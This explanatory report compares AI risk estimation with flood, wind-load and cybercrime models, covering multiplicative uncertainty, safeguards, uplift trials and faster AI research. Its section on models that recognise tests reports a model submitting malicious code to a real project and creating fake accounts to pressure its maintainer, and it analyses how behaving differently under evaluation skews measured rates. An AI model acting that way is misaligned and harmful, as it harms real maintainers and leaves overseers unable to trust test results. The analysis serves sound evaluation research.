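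### Safeguards, deployment and faster research

Some reactions take years. When a town builds a levee, people feel safer and put more houses behind it, which researchers call the levee effect. The river town had 400 houses on low ground, worth $80 million, and an expected loss of $480,000 a year from the shallower flood. A levee that halves the chance of that flood, to 1 in 100 a year, should halve the loss to $240,000. But if the town then lets the number of houses grow to 1,000, the expected loss becomes

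1/100 × $200 million × 0.3 = $600,000 per year

The town now loses more on average than it did without the levee, and when the flood comes it costs $60 million instead of $24 million.

Safeguards on AI can have the same effect. If a company halves its agents' rate of serious failure from 2 to 1 per million tasks, then gives them 30 million tasks a year instead of 10 million, failures rise from 20 to 30 a year. That may be worthwhile if the extra work is valuable, but it would be a mistake to calculate the safeguard's benefit using the old number of tasks. AI companies' safety frameworks deliberately link safeguards to the risks companies take, by making stronger safeguards a condition for releasing more dangerous models.

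Insurance can also weaken defences. Brown and Cox argue that US government support for terrorism insurance gives owners of pipelines, power grids and other infrastructure less reason to protect them, which may leave attackers with more attractive targets.

AI can also speed up research on AI, which raises the hazard from the next generation of models. An analyst who expects capability to double every year would forecast fourfold growth over two years. But if AI's help halves the doubling time in the second year, capability grows eightfold.

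Whether this feedback levels off depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. If a 10 percent gain leads to a further 5 percentage points, then 2.5 and so on, the total approaches 20 percent. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, growth continues until something else limits it, such as a shortage of computing power or slow experiments.

Anterola and colleagues do not include the risk from automated AI research in their product of factors. Such research has no single pathway to harm, but it could worsen several dangers, including loss of control over AI systems. They propose measuring AI progress, establishing its usual trend and checking whether a new model departs from it. This method is closer to CEN's check for galloping than to its load formula.

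### What can replace a fixed product

Jackson and colleagues describe most current AI risk models as snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed defence. But the two sides may respond to each other within hours during a single attack, and their usual methods change from month to month. Analysts can represent this in several ways, all more demanding than multiplication.

A game model calculates each side's best response to the other. In the version Cox recommends, the defender works out how the attacker would respond to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best result. For the two ports, the defender compares an expected loss of $50 million with one of $35 million and divides the budget. The analyst has to know the attacker's goals, resources and knowledge. Real attackers also make mistakes and follow habits, so a model that assumes a perfectly calculating opponent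 can also mispredict what they do.

When the attacker's knowledge is unclear, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. In their example with two attack plans, defending only against B could lead to 342,000 expected deaths, while dividing the defences leads to at most 144,000. However, if the attacker turns out to know nothing useful, this cautious choice results in 60,000 extra expected deaths. The method also protects only against the possibilities the analyst has listed.

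In an agent-based simulation, many attackers and defenders interact, each following their own rules. For instance, criminals might try a new target after two failures, and companies might improve their security after an attack on a neighbour. The simulation can show attacks moving between targets and repairs falling behind, without assuming that anyone finds the best strategy. But every rule is another assumption, and several sets of rules may reproduce the same past attacks while giving different forecasts. Jackson and colleagues warn of a similar problem when modellers add defenders' responses to an existing risk model.

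The remaining option is to keep the product and re-estimate its factors whenever conditions change. Workshop participants generally preferred updating in response to events over updating only on fixed dates. Such events include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. Updating this way requires someone to record the assumption behind each number and watch for signs that it no longer holds. Participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. A single ransomware scenario had already required 50 estimates from each of nine experts.

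Frequent updates also cannot predict what a new defence will do. In the two-port example, the defender would learn that the attacker had moved to port B only after spending the budget on port A. A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation with the attacker at the next most attractive target. In this example, the saving from defending A then falls from $50 million to $10 million, which is enough to change the decision. If the saving had barely changed, the fixed product would have been adequate.

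## How uncertain is the product, and can it be tested?

Every factor in a multiplicative chain has some error, and the errors multiply too. A factor is "uncertain by a factor of 3" if the analyst is 90 percent sure that its true value is between a third and three times the best guess. If five independent factors are each that uncertain, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 12.

Logarithms explain this figure, because they turn multiplication into addition. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The variances of the logarithms therefore add, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of factors. For n factors that are each uncertain by a factor of k,

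uncertainty of the product = k^√n

With k = 3 and n = 5, this is 3^2.24, or 11.7. If the best guesses multiply to $10 million of harm a year, the 90 percent interval runs from about $0.9 million to $117 million. The errors partly cancel because some guesses are too high and others too low. If all five were three times too low, which could happen if the factors are correlated, the product would be 243 times too low.

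The expected harm is not $10 million. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, $10 million is the median, which means the true value is as likely to be above it as below it. But at the ends of the interval, the guess is either $107 million too low or $9 million too high, so the average over all the possibilities is well above $10 million:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the product's logarithm. Each factor contributes 0.446 to σ², so five factors contribute 2.23. The mean is then about $30 million.

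| Number of factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3 | Uncertainty of the product | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | factor of 7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | factor of 12 | 3.0 |
| 10 | factor of 32 | 9.3 |

An analyst who multiplies five best guesses therefore understates expected harm by a factor of three. The error is larger if experts give the most likely value of each factor, which is below the median in a lopsided distribution. Five such values multiply to about $1.1 million, 1/28 of the expected harm. Analysts can avoid this error by asking experts for ranges, working out the mean of each factor and multiplying the means, which gives the correct expected harm if the factors are independent.

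Much of the expected harm comes from values the analyst considers unlikely. In this example, the 5 percent of possibilities above $117 million account for 44 percent of it. Two analysts with the same best guess can therefore disagree widely about expected harm.

The bell curve fits high probabilities poorly. A step probability of 0.6 can't turn out to be three times higher, so the analyst needs a curve that stops at one.

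The square-root rule also shows where better data would help. Suppose one factor is uncertain by a factor of 10 and four others by a factor of 1.5. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 11.5, and knowing the other four factors exactly would only reduce that to 10.

### How well engineers know the wind load

The errors in wind engineering are usually percentages rather than multiples. Wind speed needs the most care, because pressure depends on its square, which doubles any small percentage error. Suppose the speed is uncertain by 10 percent, the terrain and shape factors by 15 percent each and the gust factor by 10 percent. The speed contributes 20 percent, and the pressure is uncertain by

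√(20² + 15² + 15² + 10²) = 31 percent

These figures are invented, but designers must allow for such errors, so they multiply the calculated load by a safety margin called the load factor. Ellingwood and Tekie (1999) reassessed the American code's load factor in *Wind load statistics for probability-based structural design*, using newer research and a survey of experts. They recommended raising it from 1.3 to about 1.5 or 1.6.

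Part of that increase arises because Ellingwood and Tekie wanted to take the allowance for wind direction out of the load factor and list it separately. Multiplying a load factor of 1.6 by the code's present direction factor of 0.85 would bring it back down to 1.36. They also found that the old margin did not make buildings equally safe inland and on hurricane coasts.

Ellingwood and Tekie reported a high error rate in assigning sites to terrain classes. In Davenport's example, a designer who mistakes a suburb for open country uses a wind speed of 93 mph at 300 feet instead of 74 mph, which makes the mean pressure 58 percent too high. The opposite mistake makes it 37 percent too low. A percentage margin around the pressure for the correct class doesn't describe this kind of error.

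Specialist laboratories can also disagree about the same building. In 2002 two firms carried out wind-tunnel studies of the World Trade Center towers for an insurance lawsuit. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported in 2005 that the firms' estimates of the towers' response to wind differed by about 40 percent. The firms had used different methods to estimate extreme wind speeds and how wind changes with height. They had also used different methods to combine the climate data with the wind-tunnel results, and to combine the towers' sway in two directions with their twisting.

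In *Wind Speeds for the Estimation of World Trade Center Towers' Response*, Fritz, Sadek and Simiu (2006) identify the wind speeds as the main cause of the gap. If the response is proportional to the square of the speed, an 18 percent difference in speed is enough to produce all of it. They also warn that treating wind direction in very fine detail can add error. For example, dividing 40 great storms among eight directions leaves only about five storms from which to estimate each direction's extreme wind.

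Measurements on real structures can show which parts of a calculation are wrong. NIST compared its computer model of the north tower with accelerometer data from the top of the building. The tower took an average of 11.4 seconds to sway back and forth in one direction and 10.6 seconds in the other, and the model gave 11.4 and 10.7. The original design calculation had given 11.9 and 10.4. This comparison tests the tower's stiffness and mass, which the dynamic link depends on, but not the wind speeds.

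Weather stations can test the first link. If 100 stations are far enough apart to be independent, together they should record about 20 winds above their 50-year values in ten years. If they recorded 40, the wind map would almost certainly be wrong. Data from many places can therefore partly make up for a short record.

Damage surveys test the other end of the chain. After a storm, surveyors count the failed and intact roofs in each band of wind speed and compare the results with the fragility curve. The invented roof from earlier had a 5 percent chance of failing in a severe wind and a yearly failure probability of 0.0021. If 200 of 2,000 similar roofs failed in a severe wind, engineers would raise the 5 percent to 10 percent and the yearly probability to 0.0031. Engineers cannot tell from a survey alone whether the roofs were weaker than expected or the wind was stronger. To find out, they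 need instruments, such as nearby anemometers or the load sensors under the wooden house in New Brunswick.

### Which cyber conclusions survive

Cybercrime has better records than most AI risks, but its total cost is much less certain than a wind load. The $500 billion baseline that Anterola and colleagues use has a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates, calculated this baseline by combining global spending on cybersecurity with losses from two victim surveys, one of British businesses and one of American individuals, which they scaled up to the whole world. Their total leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Anterola and colleagues use the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

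Anterola and colleagues fitted the baseline values for their ten pathways to this total, but most of those values do not matter individually, because the extra harm on each pathway is

baseline harm × share of extra attempts × (success rate of extra attempts / baseline success rate)

For phishing, this is $80 billion × 0.20 × (0.12 / 0.10), or $19.2 billion. Doubling the number of attempts and halving the loss per success would give the same answer. The result depends on the pathway's share of the $500 billion and on judgements about how many attempts AI adds and how often they succeed.

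The first six pathways, which cover common crime and attacks on large organisations, each grow by 12 to 24 percent. If they made up all cybercrime, the extra harm would be $60 billion to $120 billion, however the $500 billion was divided among them. The size of the baseline has a larger effect.

| Release condition | Extra harm if the baseline is $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
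| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

The estimated harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion benchmark across the whole interval. Even with the lowest baseline, the harm would stay below the benchmark only if AI added less than 1 percent to cybercrime, and Anterola and colleagues assume it adds 13.6 percent. Their conclusion therefore holds despite large errors in the baseline and in their judgements about AI attacks. It would not hold if AI-assisted defence prevented nearly as much harm as AI-assisted attacks caused.

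The conclusion that vetted access stays below $1 billion is much weaker, because it depends on release multipliers that nobody has measured. Leaving leaks aside, if each of a multiplier's four terms is uncertain by a factor of 2, the multiplier is uncertain by a factor of 2^√4, or 4. Four times $0.32 billion is $1.28 billion, which exceeds the benchmark even with the central baseline. Anterola and colleagues accept that this result depends on their calibration and limit their strong claims to public access. The ranking of release conditions is the same for every baseline, but only because they assumed that ranking when they chose the multipliers.

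Varying the inputs of one model can make the answer look more certain than it is. Anterola and colleagues varied two of the seven step probabilities for attacks on large organisations, and the chance of success ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12. Their other estimate of the same quantity, from the cyber range, is 0.60, so the choice of method changes the result far more than the uncertainty in those two steps does.

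The proposed safeguard rule avoids the dollar figures, but its result depends heavily on the number of attempts. The rule applies when the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's completion rate is above zero, and with the exact interval specified, a single completion is always enough. A model that completes the range 5 percent of the time would therefore trigger the rule in 40 percent of tests with ten attempts and 92 percent of tests with fifty. The number of attempts needs to be large enough as well as fixed in advance.

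### Testing without outcomes

People usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as actuaries do with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is impossible for AI catastrophes that have never occurred, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Near misses might substitute, but few people document them well.

A period without a catastrophe provides little evidence about the yearly risk. The chance of ten such years is 90 percent if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and 35 percent if it is 10 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 2.6 to 1.

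The experts at the workshop did not solve this problem, but they suggested partial checks. One is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies one input across its plausible range. An error in that input matters little if the answer hardly changes, but nobody should rely on a single figure if the answer ranges from trivial to enormous.

The modeller can also check whether the inputs rank the same in importance when different experts supply the numbers. One measure of importance is the Shapley value, which is an input's effect on the result, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. A model with a stable ranking is consistent but may still be wrong.

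Experiments provide stronger evidence about individual factors. In an uplift trial, researchers give an AI model to some novices but not others and set both groups the same hacking task. They can then compare the difference in success with the experts' estimate before using the result to update the risk model.

Such trials have to be fairly large. If experts predict that AI raises the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, a trial with 50 people in each group would produce about five successes without AI and ten with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Each group needs about 200 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. A trial also tests only one part of the chain, as the accelerometers on the north tower did. It doesn't test the estimates of the number of attackers or the damage.

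Records of past cyberattacks can test some of the remaining factors, but damage estimates vary widely between sources, and the records rarely show whether AI helped. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks without AI to become harder to identify as criminals come to use AI routinely. Trials may then be the only way to measure the baseline without AI.

They also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. Suppose the estimated yearly harm is $1 billion in one model and $50 billion in another, but safeguard A prevents more harm than safeguard B in both. A regulator could use that agreement to choose A over B, but not to decide whether A is worth $5 billion a year.

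Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those with greater predictive skill, which they can measure every day. Models of AI catastrophe have no track record on which to base such weights. Agreement between models can also come from shared inputs. Anterola and colleagues took most of the probabilities for their seven steps from the SaferAI study, so a match between the two on those steps would not be independent confirmation.

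### Faster progress

A return period assumes a stable climate, but AI capabilities are changing, and at an increasing pace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

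The exact rate is uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the measured increase at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

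Suppose an AI-enabled disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in the first year. The chance that it happens within five years depends heavily on how fast the yearly chance grows.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1 percent | 4.9% |
| Doubles every two years | 10.8% |
| Doubles every year | 28% |

These growth rates are invented, and faster progress on benchmarks may not bring an equally fast rise in harm. But calling the disaster a "100-year event" would be accurate only in the first row. When a hazard is changing, an analyst should give the probability for a stated period and say which AI models it covers.

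Faster progress also makes evidence go out of date sooner. An uplift trial may take months to organise, and by the time the results appear, criminals may be using a much stronger model.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a storm, an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, so its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

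In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in a simulated setting. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

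Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

The two explanations have very different implications for a risk estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks it believes are real and 1 percent of tasks it believes are tests, and that it recognises 80 percent of tests. The measured rate is

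0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model always recognises real tasks as real, it misbehaves in 10 percent of them in use. A better-trained model that misbehaves in 2.8 percent of tasks, whether or not it believes they are real, would get the same test result. Running more tests would make the 2.8 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of the two models the tester has.

The bias can also go the other way. A model that attacks because it thinks its victims are simulated might behave better if it knew they were real. But the maintainer in the July incident was real, so the attack could still do harm even though the model believed it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

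### Expected harm and irreversible loss

Even an accurate estimate of expected harm can obscure the risk of an irreversible loss. In Anterola and colleagues' table, AI-enabled national-scale attacks add only $2.4 million a year to the $67.9 billion total, because they are so unlikely to succeed. A change that doubled their probability but cut the extra phishing by 1 percent would appear to save about $190 million a year. If a national-scale attack could permanently destroy a country's institutions, that saving might not be nearly enough to justify doubling the risk.

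Repeating a risk makes the difference clearer. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on each round of a game, with a 90 percent chance of doubling the money and a 10 percent chance of losing it all. The expected amount grows by 80 percent a round, so every round looks attractive. But after 20 rounds, the gambler has an 88 percent chance of having nothing. The average stays high because of the 12 percent of cases in which the gambler wins every round. Nobody can make up for a permanent catastrophe in later years the way a company can make up for a recoverable loss.

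An average yearly probability is also not enough to calculate the chance of an irreversible loss over a long period. If the yearly chance is known to be 1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 63 percent. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, the average is still 1 percent, but the chance within a century is 47 percent. The expected harm in the first year is the same in both cases.
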